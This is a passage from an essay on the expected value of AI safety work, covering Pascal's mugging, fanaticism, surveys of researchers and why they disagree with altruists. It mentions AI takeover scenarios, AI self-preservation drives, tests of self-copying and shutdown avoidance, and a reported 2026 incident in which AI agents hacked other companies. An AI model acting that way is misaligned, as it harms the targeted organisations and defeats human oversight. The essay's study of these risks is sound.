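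Other adjustments matter less, and might shrink or enlarge the gap by a factor of two or three. A young child who escapes malaria may gain 60 years of life, while the average victim of a global disaster would lose perhaps 40. An AI takeover might also leave most people alive but powerless. In the other direction, an alignment researcher can donate part of her salary.

### Counting future generations

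Human extinction would also prevent all future human lives. In his 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Nick Bostrom estimated that the Earth could support at least 10¹⁶ more lives if a billion people at a time lived on it for a billion years. Lowering the chance of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then save 100 million lives in expectation. With these future lives included, the sceptic's career would save about 7 billion lives in expectation instead of 5,700.

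Bostrom's larger estimate was 10⁵² lives, for a civilisation that settles space and runs minds on computers. He supposed that this estimate had only a 1% chance of being right, and that someone lowered the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point. He valued that reduction at a hundred billion times a billion lives, or 10²⁰. A reader rightly questioned this figure in the forum thread *help me understand this expected value calculation*, because 10⁵² × 0.01 × 10⁻²⁰ is 10³⁰. Bostrom had understated his answer by a factor of ten billion, but the error does not change his conclusion. With stakes that large, almost any project with some chance of helping looks better than preventing malaria, so the total does little to distinguish good projects from poor ones.

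Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, use smaller figures and a more careful argument. They defend the view that the most important feature of what people do today is its effect on the far future. They agree that most effects fade, but argue that some states of the world would last extremely long once entered. Extinction is one such state, and a civilisation ruled by a superintelligent AI with fixed goals might be another. If people can now raise the chance that the world settles into a better lasting state, the benefit does not fade.

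They put the chance of an AI catastrophe as bad as extinction at 0.1% or more over the coming century, well below the 1–10% they found typical of expert judgement. They estimate that $1 billion of careful spending would avert at least 1% of such catastrophes. Multiplying these gives a reduction in risk of one in 100,000 for $1 billion, or one in a trillion for $100. The value of that $100 then depends on how many lives are at stake. The last row below extends their calculation to people alive today.

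| Estimate | Lives at stake | Expected lives saved per $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Main | 10²⁴ | 1 trillion |
| Low | 10¹⁸ | 1 million |
| Restricted | 10¹⁴ | 100 |
| Present people only | 8 × 10⁹ | 0.008 |

By comparison, the paper estimates that $100 spent on mosquito nets saves 0.025 lives. Even its restricted estimate, which leaves out space settlement and digital minds, favours AI work by a factor of 4,000. That estimate of 10¹⁴ future lives requires little optimism. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper reaches it by assuming a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts another billion years, with ten billion lives a century.

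If only present people count, AI work costs $12,500 per life saved on the same figures, two to four times as much as GiveWell's charities. Someone who thinks the risk is as low as 0.1% therefore has to count future generations to justify choosing AI work over those charities. But if the risk is 1%, the bottom of the expert range, AI work costs $1,250 per life saved, which is less than the charities even if only present people count.

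Greaves and MacAskill admit that no hard quantitative evidence supports estimates for AI safety. The vision researcher would first dispute the claim that $1 billion averts 1% of catastrophes. On the restricted estimate, though, AI work still does more good than bed nets unless $1 billion averts fewer than one catastrophe in 400,000. To reject their conclusion altogether, a person who expected only 10¹⁴ future lives would also have to put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.001% and think that $1 billion would avert only 0.001% of such catastrophes. They call this combination unreasonable but acknowledge that others may disagree.

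The totals also depend on ethics. Beckstead, in *Global Priority Setting and Existential Risk*, lists four questions that decide how much existential risk matters:

- Is it important that people exist in the future?
- Does each further period of human flourishing add less value than the one before?
- Should people discount future benefits?
- Should they maximise expected value in one-off gambles with low odds and high stakes?

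He answers yes, no, no and yes. The answer about discounting matters a lot. If lives count for 1% less with each year of delay, a life a thousand years from now counts for about 0.004% of a present one, and the entire future counts for about as much as a single century would without discounting. Greaves and MacAskill say moral philosophers almost unanimously reject this kind of discounting. Economists are more divided, and 38% of specialists rejected it in a survey Greaves and MacAskill cite.

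The case for AI work depends less than the case for asteroid defence on the view that creating more happy people is good. An asteroid that caused human extinction would leave nobody behind, and some philosophers hold that people who never exist lose nothing. In many AI disasters, a large population would live on under an indifferent machine or a dictator whom nobody could remove. Preventing such a disaster would help people who would exist either way.

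### Pascal's mugging and fanaticism

All of these calculations multiply a small probability by a large number. Eliezer Yudkowsky named a case where this seems to go wrong "Pascal's mugging", and Bostrom turned it into a short dialogue in 2009. An unarmed stranger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with a reward. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the stranger claims magical powers and promises far more. Pascal thinks the claim is almost certainly false but cannot give it a probability of zero, so the stranger can keep raising the reward until handing over the wallet has the higher expected value.

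Robin Hanson has suggested that the more the mugger promises, the more Pascal should doubt him. Very few people can ever be in a position to decide the fate of a trillion others, so any claim to be in that position should start with a correspondingly low probability. This would give Pascal reason to refuse the mugger, but the same reduction in probability would also cancel much of what longtermists gain by counting 10²⁴ future lives.

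In a simpler example from Greaves and MacAskill, you can either save a thousand lives for certain or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble has a thousand times the expected value, but if you take it, you will almost certainly save no one and the thousand people will die. In decision theory, fanaticism is the view that a large enough prize always makes such a gamble better than the certain option. Greaves and MacAskill regard the objection to fanaticism as one of the most plausible ways their argument could fail.

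Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas found a paradox that makes fanaticism hard to avoid. Most people would swap the certainty of saving 1,000 lives for a 99% chance of saving 10,000. The next swap is for a 98% chance of saving 100,000, and each one after that also gives up a hundredth of the remaining probability and multiplies the lives by ten. Every swap looks like an excellent deal, but someone who accepts about 2,750 of them ends up with a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a number of people that takes more than 2,700 digits to write.

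You can accept that this final gamble is better than saving the thousand, which is fanaticism. You can refuse one of the swaps, but then you must hold that at some point no increase in the number of lives, however vast, makes up for a slightly lower chance. Beckstead and Thomas call this timidity and show that it leads to extreme caution in some cases. Or you can accept every swap as an improvement and still deny that the last gamble is better than the first option. Someone could then lead you through a series of trades, each of which you prefer, and leave you where you started or worse off.

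Wilkinson (2020), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, accepts the gamble because he thinks the alternatives are worse. In an example from Harris's *Summary* of his paper, a donor with £1,500 can buy mosquito nets and probably save a life, or support a project to simulate brains on computers so that valuable life can go on indefinitely. The project is probably physically impossible, but its expected value is much higher. Wilkinson argues that someone who always refuses such gambles faces further problems besides turning down attractive trades:

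- She must rank pairs of gambles with the same structure in inconsistent ways, or else let absurdly small differences in probability reverse her ranking.
- Her choice can depend on events that she cannot affect. If extra value matters less when the world already contains a lot of it, she may have to find out how well life went in ancient Egypt before she can choose a charity.
- She may know that she would prefer the gamble whatever the historians told her, and still refuse it until they do.

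These are real problems, but they are objections to rules that apply to every possible gamble. A donor can be surer that she should buy the nets than she is of any of the principles Wilkinson relies on. She would then have no theory to support her judgment, which is uncomfortable but common in ethics.

Another objection is that small benefits to many people don't add up. A career that lowers the risk by one in 300,000 gives each of 8 billion people a benefit too slight to notice. GiveWell's cost estimates imply that about one mosquito net in 900 saves a life, so each net gives the people under it a much larger benefit. Greaves and MacAskill reply that a Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War would also have benefited each other person almost not at all, yet may still have had a duty to fight. They concede that he would not have been giving up a chance to save many identified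 people. Malaria charities can't identify in advance whom they will save, but they give each person a much larger share of the benefit.

### Ignoring tiny probabilities

The philosopher Bradley Monton proposes a simpler remedy in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019). He argues that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake, which would allow Pascal to refuse to hand over his wallet.

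A rule for ignoring small probabilities needs a threshold, and any choice looks arbitrary. In the eighteenth century, the naturalist Buffon suggested one in 10,000, roughly the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within the day, which men of that age ignored. Monton sets his threshold at around one in two quadrillion. Under Buffon's threshold, neither the moderate nor the sceptic should work on alignment, since the shifts in probability they expect from it are about one in 300,000 and one in 1.4 million, respectively. Under Monton's, both should still take the chance seriously.

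Even modest donations pass Monton's test. Greaves and MacAskill imagine that $10 billion lowers the risk of extinction by one in 100,000 and that a philanthropist gives $10,000 of it. Her share of the reduction is one in 100 billion, though they give the figure as one in ten billion. They admit that everyday life offers few examples of people acting on such odds. The nearest they find is wearing a seat belt for a one-mile drive, which lowers the chance of death by about one in a billion. Over 500,000 miles, these reductions add up to about one in 2,000, so a driver who ignored each one would take a total risk that she would not ignore.

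A probability threshold high enough to dismiss a career in alignment may also rule out voting to improve an election's result. Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin estimated that an average American voter had about one chance in 60 million of deciding the 2008 presidential election. If the better candidate would make each of 300 million people $1,000 better off, a vote was worth about $5,000 to the country. Anyone who ignores chances below one in a million would have to treat both that vote and the career as worthless. Many people vote out of duty or loyalty, and they could accept the threshold and still vote. But someone who votes to improve the result can't consistently call a career in alignment pointless merely because it is unlikely to make a difference.

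The proposal to ignore very small probabilities works worst for work that people do together. Suppose that 10,000 safety workers can lower the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which would save 80 million lives in expectation. Each worker's share of that reduction is one in a million. If they all ignore probabilities below one in 100,000, each concludes that her own work is worth nothing, and no one does it. A government that could hire all 10,000 would go ahead under the same rule, because the whole effort has a one in 100 chance of preventing disaster.

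One fix is to apply the threshold to the joint effort instead of each person's share. Voters and safety workers would then pass it, but the mugger would still fail, because his story would be no more credible if a million people gave him their wallets. However, a researcher chooses only for herself, and she would have to decide which effort she belongs to. Someone with a hopeless idea could then pass the threshold by counting himself as part of a promising field.

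### Whether the case needs tiny probabilities

Many altruists think this debate is beside the point because the chance of an AI disaster is at least several per cent and few people are trying to prevent it, so one more person has a reasonable chance of helping. People also regularly act on small probabilities. According to Greaves and MacAskill, cycling 35 miles carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, and wearing a helmet isn't considered fanatical. The moderate's shift of one in 300,000 is larger than that risk, and the sceptic's is only slightly smaller. In 2016 Karnofsky thought the possible stakes were high enough to justify the work even if it had only a 10% chance of proving relevant within 20 years. He described this as a bet on a low probability, but one in ten is far higher than the mugger's odds.

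The reply answers the charge of Pascal's mugging but not the vision researcher's objection, because we would also expect a large risk and an almost empty field if nobody knew how to solve the problem. Altruists still have to show that more people would make disaster less likely, and someone who has no idea whether the work helps or harms will not accept that claim.

Suppose that disaster has a 10% chance of happening and would kill 8 billion people. The table gives roughly the share of that risk that the whole field must eliminate for its average member to save as many lives as the donor.

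| People in the field | To match giving $20,000 a year | To match giving $100,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 in 9,000 | 1 in 1,800 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 450 | 1 in 90 |

If the field has 500 people, the vision researcher would prefer the smaller donor's career only if she thought that their lifetimes of work would together avert fewer than one disaster in 9,000. She might believe this of mathematical research on machines that nobody can yet describe, but it is harder to believe of everything 500 people could try. In a field of 10,000, much weaker doubts would justify the same choice, particularly since the next person to join probably adds less than the average. Altruists who say that hardly anyone works on the problem therefore need to keep checking that this is still true.

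Greaves and MacAskill set doubters a much higher standard. They point out that society could pay for research into which projects would help, or invest money until a good project appeared. To defeat their argument, a doubter must claim that every present option has a negligible effect on the far future's expected value, and that almost certainly nobody will find a better one. The standard is so high because they count up to 10²⁴ lives, which makes even a minute effect valuable. Altruists who use those numbers to defend a project with almost no chance of success are relying on tiny probabilities. To avoid this, they have to show that the field as a whole has a realistic chance of preventing a disaster.

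## What explains the gap between researchers and altruists

The vision researcher turned down five years of alignment funding, while an effective altruist with the same training might have taken it at once. Altruists may be more willing to act on a chance that most people would ignore as too small, in this case the chance that one person's own work prevents a disaster. The chance of the disaster itself is not that small, since the median AI researcher puts it at 5–10%.

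### Five explanations

Researchers and altruists could differ for at least five reasons, which lead us to expect different things.

| Explanation | What we should find if it is right |
|---|---|
| Small shifts: altruists act on smaller changes in probability | The groups agree about how much one career would change, and still choose differently |
| Beliefs: the groups disagree about when the transition will come and what early work can achieve | Their estimates differ, and people who revise their estimates change their plans |
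| Selection: worried people move into safety work | Safety workers were already worried when they joined |
| Familiarity: researchers know the safety arguments less well | Doubt shrinks as people learn the arguments |
| Incentives: careers, funding and professional norms reward other work | Opinions follow employers, and people speak up when it becomes safe to do so |

All five explanations could be partly true. Selection, familiarity and incentives can each explain why the groups hold different beliefs, so evidence for one of them is often evidence for the beliefs explanation too. Small shifts and incentives are the hardest pair to tell apart, because under either one a researcher could agree with an altruist about every fact and still stay in computer vision. She might stay because the odds seem too low, or because vision pays better and her colleagues respect it.

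Different goals probably don't explain the gap. *Why They Disagree* sorts the premises of the AI risk debate into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones, and notes that people stay divided even though they all want to avoid a catastrophe.

### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out why informed people disagree so much about AI risk. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought 22 people together for eight weeks in April and May 2023, and described the study in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The journal *Risk Analysis* published a version in 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

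Half of the participants were sceptics. Nine were superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, and two were experts in relevant fields. The other half were concerned about AI. They were safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well, and staff at Open Philanthropy or other effective altruists had recommended most of them. The sceptics read essays by Holden Karnofsky and questioned specialists in AI risk. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

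They argued about the chance of an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The figures below are medians.

| Question | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, first estimate | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, final estimate | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills over 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
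| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| At least one of several terrible outcomes from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The two sides hardly converged. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six did so because of how governments and the public had responded to AI risk, not because the sceptics had persuaded them. Some sceptics raised their estimates and others lowered them. Yet both sides could summarise the opposing arguments well, so ignorance of those arguments cannot explain their disagreement, at least among people like these.

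Rosenberg and colleagues also asked participants to find cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and would do most to change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair from opposite sides, learning the answer would narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average. To illustrate the effect of a good crux, they describe a sceptic who starts at 1% and considers an event with a 20% chance of happening. Her estimate would rise to about 3.4% if the event happened, still far below the concerned group's, and fall to 0.4% if it didn't.

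Most of the disagreement was about what happens after AI overtakes people at most kinds of thinking. The sceptics gave that a 90% chance of happening by 2100 but expected AI to take much longer to run the world. They also doubted that AI systems would commonly develop goals that lead to extinction, thought it would be hard to kill everyone, and had more faith in society's response. They based these estimates on the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from what happened to large mammals when humans arrived, and put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps.

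These answers suggest that the gap comes more from different beliefs about the probabilities than from different attitudes to long odds. The final estimates differ by a factor of about 170, which is more than enough to make people choose different careers even if they feel the same way about long odds. Some of the sceptics also thought that low probabilities were worth acting on. One wrote that governments should respond to a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying just as they would to a 25% chance.

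However, the study is an imperfect guide to the views of AI researchers, whose median estimate of 5–10% lies between those of the two camps. The institute chose people because they disagreed, and most of its sceptics were not AI experts. It also asked about the danger, not the value of early work. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.12% would spend less on the problem even if she knew exactly how to solve it, so her doubt is different from the vision researcher's.

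### What researchers know about the safety arguments

Severin Field argues in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) that much scepticism most likely comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. He emailed 1,090 people, mainly authors at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 replied. About two-thirds of those who gave their occupation were academics, a sixth worked in industry and 9% did safety research. Field defined AGI as AI that does scientific research better than the best human scientists, and asked how far respondents agreed with nine statements based on objections raised by Vael Gates's interviewees.

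The answers fell into two clusters. Some respondents saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch off a system that behaved badly, and that talk of catastrophe was overstated. Others saw AI as an uncontrollable agent, expected advanced systems to develop self-preservation drives, and thought technical researchers should worry about catastrophic risks.

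Two of the statements bear directly on the vision researcher. Of the respondents, 42% agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about, and 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. If the same people rated both statements, at least 19% must have agreed with both. Some of them may have been thinking of catastrophes without AGI, but this is about as close as any survey comes to finding researchers who think as she does.

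Field also found that only 17% thought safety work often slowed progress and wasted time. The groups differed in a more revealing way on whether existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI. Safety researchers' agreement averaged 3.57 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 2.40 for academics and 2.29 for people in industry. Someone who thinks present methods can't lead to AGI will expect research on present systems not to apply to it, whatever she thinks of small probabilities.

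Many respondents lacked basic knowledge of the field. A third had at most heard of the alignment problem, and 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would all have reason to protect themselves and gather resources. Twenty-one percent knew this idea well or fairly well, though Field's abstract misreports that figure as the share who had heard of it. People who knew the terms were more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, or ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of everyone else.

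People who knew more about instrumental convergence were modestly less likely to think catastrophic risks overstated. The correlation was −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's answers. The safety researchers in the sample may have produced part of it, since they know the terms and are professionally concerned with the risks. Probably only seven of them rated the statements, since all nine of their average scores are multiples of one-seventh. Most came from a Cambridge fellowship programme that also funded the survey.

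Even a solid correlation would not show that learning the arguments makes people worry, because people who already worry have more reason to read them. Field tested this by giving each respondent one of four short passages. Three were warnings about advanced technology, by Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was an ordinary news article about AI that did not mention extinction. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. With 87 people spread over four passages, the test could have detected only a large effect, and five minutes of reading was unlikely to overturn people's views of their own profession. Still, 80 hours did not change the sceptical forecasters' minds either. Teaching researchers the arguments, which they often don't know, would probably narrow the gap a little,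 but many would still disagree.

### Laboratories and universities

In *Facing ai extinction*, a 2023 comment piece for *New Scientist*, David Krueger wrote that he thought the main reasons for other researchers' lack of worry were "cultural and historical". Krueger, a machine-learning researcher who has warned about extinction for years, reached this view after ten years in the field. Before 2012 he did not expect human-level AI in his lifetime, and he assumed that other researchers had good reasons not to worry. By his account, after several cycles of hype and disappointment, most researchers narrowed their ambitions to specific tasks, such as driving a car, and stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded in replicating human intelligence. When outsiders raised the question again, researchers dismissed them as ignorant. He added that no safe experiment can show whether a system would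 kill everyone, which makes the worry easy for an experimental field to dismiss.

Krueger later helped collect evidence on this. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger asked what researchers expect if AI takes over AI research. They invited 182 people and interviewed 25 in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the other five came from nonprofits or elsewhere in industry.

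Twenty of the 25 interviewees, including at least four of the nine academics, called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They disagreed more about what would follow. Laboratory researchers mostly saw a clear path from better AI coding to AI that can run whole research projects. Academics more often saw major obstacles and doubted that progress would become explosive. One doctoral student thought current language models could not produce ideas that change a field, partly because nobody can recognise such an idea in advance. A professor, however, saw nothing to stop AI from doing a doctoral student's job.

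Every interviewee at a frontier company reported regular discussions of these scenarios at work, which their leaders encouraged. In universities, raising them could be risky. One interviewee said that academics who do so may end up "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and another said they feared losing funding. A professor said that academics treat criticism as a sign of competence. These accounts support the incentives explanation, but companies have incentives too, since they answer to investors and have reason to exaggerate how fast they are moving.

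Laboratory staff may also have better evidence. One former employee said that people inside had watched the systems improve every two years and had seen earlier arguments for a slowdown fail. Others mentioned selection, because "deep believers" tend to leave academia for the laboratories. Evidence, selection and office culture all predict the same divide, and 25 interviews cannot separate them. Following people who change jobs would help. If a professor joins a laboratory as a sceptic and becomes a believer within a year, selection cannot explain the change, but evidence or office culture could. The four former laboratory researchers had mixed views of the path ahead, which suggests that working at a laboratory does not by itself determine what someone believes.

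Field and colleagues warn that their sample was not random. They found ten of the 25 participants through personal networks and recommendations, and most of the others through papers and workshops on self-improving AI or related topics. An academic who publishes on self-improving AI already considers the subject respectable, so the average professor is probably more doubtful than the nine in the study, and the true gap between universities and laboratories may be wider. Krueger's account is also not independent of the interviews, since he helped design the study.

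### A test from 2026

If beliefs about timing drive the gap, researchers should become more concerned as forecasts shorten. The AI Impacts surveys offer weak support for this. The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved much further between the 2022 and 2023 rounds than between 2023 and 2024, but the median estimate of extinction risk rose only in the later interval. If dates were all that mattered, concern should have risen most in the earlier one.

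These questions are an imperfect test because shorter timelines make early work more likely to be relevant without necessarily making the outcome more dangerous. The survey's question about the value of alignment work today would be a better measure, but press accounts of the 2024 round don't include figures for it.

A much more visible change came on 28 July 2026, when employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", in which they asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary. The letter had 1,134 signatories at launch, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and over 1,200 a day later, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). Willison (2026) counts 1,324, including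 Ilya Sutskever and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

The signatories supported early work because they wanted the tools to exist before anyone needed them. They did not call for a slowdown at that point. They also did not say how likely a disaster was, or that alignment research done decades ahead would have been worthwhile. Many of them may have thought the need was close.

Shorter forecasts may have prompted the letter. The AI Futures Project had brought its forecast dates forward in April, and people in the laboratories could see the progress. But the letter may instead have been prompted by a much more recent event. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that on 21 July OpenAI revealed that its agents were behind the attack on Hugging Face and had also hacked into another company, Modal Labs. Sam Altman called it the first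 security breach he had experienced "viscerally". He later said that the industry might have to pace AI development to give society time to adapt.

The letter came out a week after that disclosure and about three months after the April forecasts, so the breach looks like the stronger trigger, though the organisers may have begun collecting signatures earlier. A breach like this changes beliefs about how dangerous AI is more than beliefs about when human-level AI will arrive. It may also change beliefs about tractability, since it gives researchers a concrete failure to study. The sceptical forecasters of 2023 said they would respond to demonstrations of dangerous behaviour, not to theory. The breach is closer to such a demonstration than anything they could have pointed to then, and it would be well worth asking the same 22 people again.

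Signing also carried little risk by then. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the letter, and OpenAI endorsed its aim in a statement that Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The company wrote that AI progress might one day be so fast that the world would need to pace it. An employee has little to fear from agreeing in public with her own chief scientist. The incentives explanation therefore predicts a rush of signatures at that point, even if no one's private opinion had changed.

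Every signatory at the launch worked for a company building frontier models, so the letter provides no information about academics, who make up much of the AI Impacts sample and seem to be more doubtful. It doesn't fully represent the companies either. Google and Meta alone employ more than 200,000 people, and although most of them don't build AI models, many who do must have declined to sign or never seen the letter.

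In September several prominent researchers went further and backed an Anthropic researcher's warning that AI could cause human extinction (Chivers 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). One of them, Paul Christiano, said he saw a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". In 2019 he had been one of the five relative optimists AI Impacts interviewed. His alarm shows that a nearer date can change the mood of people who already took the problem seriously. He had worked on alignment for most of his career, so he was never on the vision researcher's side of the gap.

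Geoffrey Hinton's change of mind is more informative, because he had spent decades building neural networks. When he left Google in 2023, he said he had once thought that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, and no longer did. The beliefs explanation predicts this. But he also said he had left so that he could speak freely about the dangers, and at 75 he had no career to protect, so incentives may have affected when he made his view public. He is also only one researcher in a field of many thousands, so his case cannot show what researchers in general think.

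### How far to trust the altruists

An explanation of the gap should account for the altruists' beliefs as well as the researchers', without assuming that the altruists are right. Selection alone could make a community of worried people look better informed than it is. Suppose that 10,000 researchers examine the case for AI risk honestly, and 200 of them conclude that disaster is more likely than not. If those 200 go into safety work and the rest carry on as before, a survey of the safety field will show that nearly everyone who has studied the question full-time expects disaster, even though 98% of the people who looked at the evidence did not find it that alarming.

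Surveys of safety workers therefore need careful handling. In February 2026, 59 people due to attend a summit on existential risk gave a median estimate of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, and a median date of 2033 for AGI. In the discussion beneath *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, an organiser conceded that memos circulated among attendees could sway the answers, but thought that many people had completed the survey first. A bigger problem than the memos is that people go to such a summit because they already think the risk is high.

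The evidence for AI risk is also thinner than the evidence for some other dangers. Toby Ord ranks AI as the greatest existential risk of the century in his 2020 book *The Precipice*, but calls the case for it the most speculative in the book. The thin evidence might partly explain the ranking. Suppose someone starts by giving each of ten unfamiliar dangers a 10% chance of ending civilisation. Climate scientists and astronomers can then use models and observations to bring most of those estimates down. If nobody has comparable tools for AI, her estimate for AI stays at 10%. She would be right not to lower it without a reason, but AI would top her list as much because of missing evidence as because of anything known about AI.

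Altruists have professional incentives too. A safety researcher's salary and standing depend on the danger being real, just as a vision researcher's depend on vision being worth studying. Open Philanthropy paid for the forecasters' debate, recommended many of its concerned participants and is one of the main funders of safety research. This doesn't make the altruists wrong, and academics who fear looking like cranks aren't neutral either. But if each group's beliefs partly depend on who joined it and what it rewards, the size of the gap is little evidence of which side is closer to the truth.

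Social influence also affects both sides. For each group in the 2023 debate, one of the most informative cruxes was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because people would take such a change as a sign of important new evidence. This inference is sensible for one person, but if everyone waits for their peers to change their minds first, a group can keep its opinion long after the evidence has changed.

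### How much small shifts explain

The clearest evidence against the small-shift explanation comes from altruists who changed their plans, or said they would, when the facts changed. Karnofsky held back while he thought current technical work would probably be irrelevant, Shlegeris would have reconsidered his career if AGI were more than 50 years away, and Ord once advised leaving most direct research for later. All three accept that small chances can be worth taking, but if they had shared the vision researcher's beliefs about timing and relevance, they would have given advice close to hers.

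Researchers' stated reasons support the same conclusion. In Gates's interviews, researchers did not commonly say that their work would help but the chance was too small to bother with. However, few people think about careers in those terms unless asked, and most researchers have probably never estimated the effect of their own work.

A difference in attitude toward long odds better explains who looked into the subject in the first place. In 2010, when nearly everyone thought human-level AI was decades away, an ordinary researcher had little reason to spend weeks studying it. Someone who took long odds seriously had a reason to do so, and might have come away believing the odds were better than they first seemed. The difference in attitude could then have led to a difference in belief, and a later survey of the two groups would find only the difference in belief.

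Small shifts probably explain a minor part of today's gap and somewhat more of its origin. Most of the rest seems to be disagreement about facts, especially about whether current work applies to the systems that will matter and how AI will behave once it outperforms people. Selection and professional norms sustain that disagreement. Familiarity matters less than many safety advocates hope. These judgements rest on indirect evidence, because nobody has asked both groups the decisive question.

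A survey team could state the facts in the question, so that only attitudes could differ. For example, it could ask, "Suppose you knew that spending the rest of your career on AI safety would lower the chance of human extinction by one in ten million, for the same pay and status as your present work. Should you do it?" With 8 billion people alive, that is 800 lives in expectation. The team could ask this question of a random half of the researchers and a random half of the altruists, and ask the rest about a career that would save 800 lives for certain. Other respondents could get one of the same two questions with larger stakes, either a reduction of one in 100,000 or 80,000 lives saved for certain.

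If researchers accepted the certain lives and refused the gamble while altruists accepted both, attitudes to small probabilities would be a cause of the gap. If both groups treated the two offers alike, the explanation would fail. The team would also need to ask how large each respondent thinks the shift in probability would actually be, because reluctance to act on a shift of one in ten million doesn't matter for a researcher who puts it at one in a thousand, or at zero.
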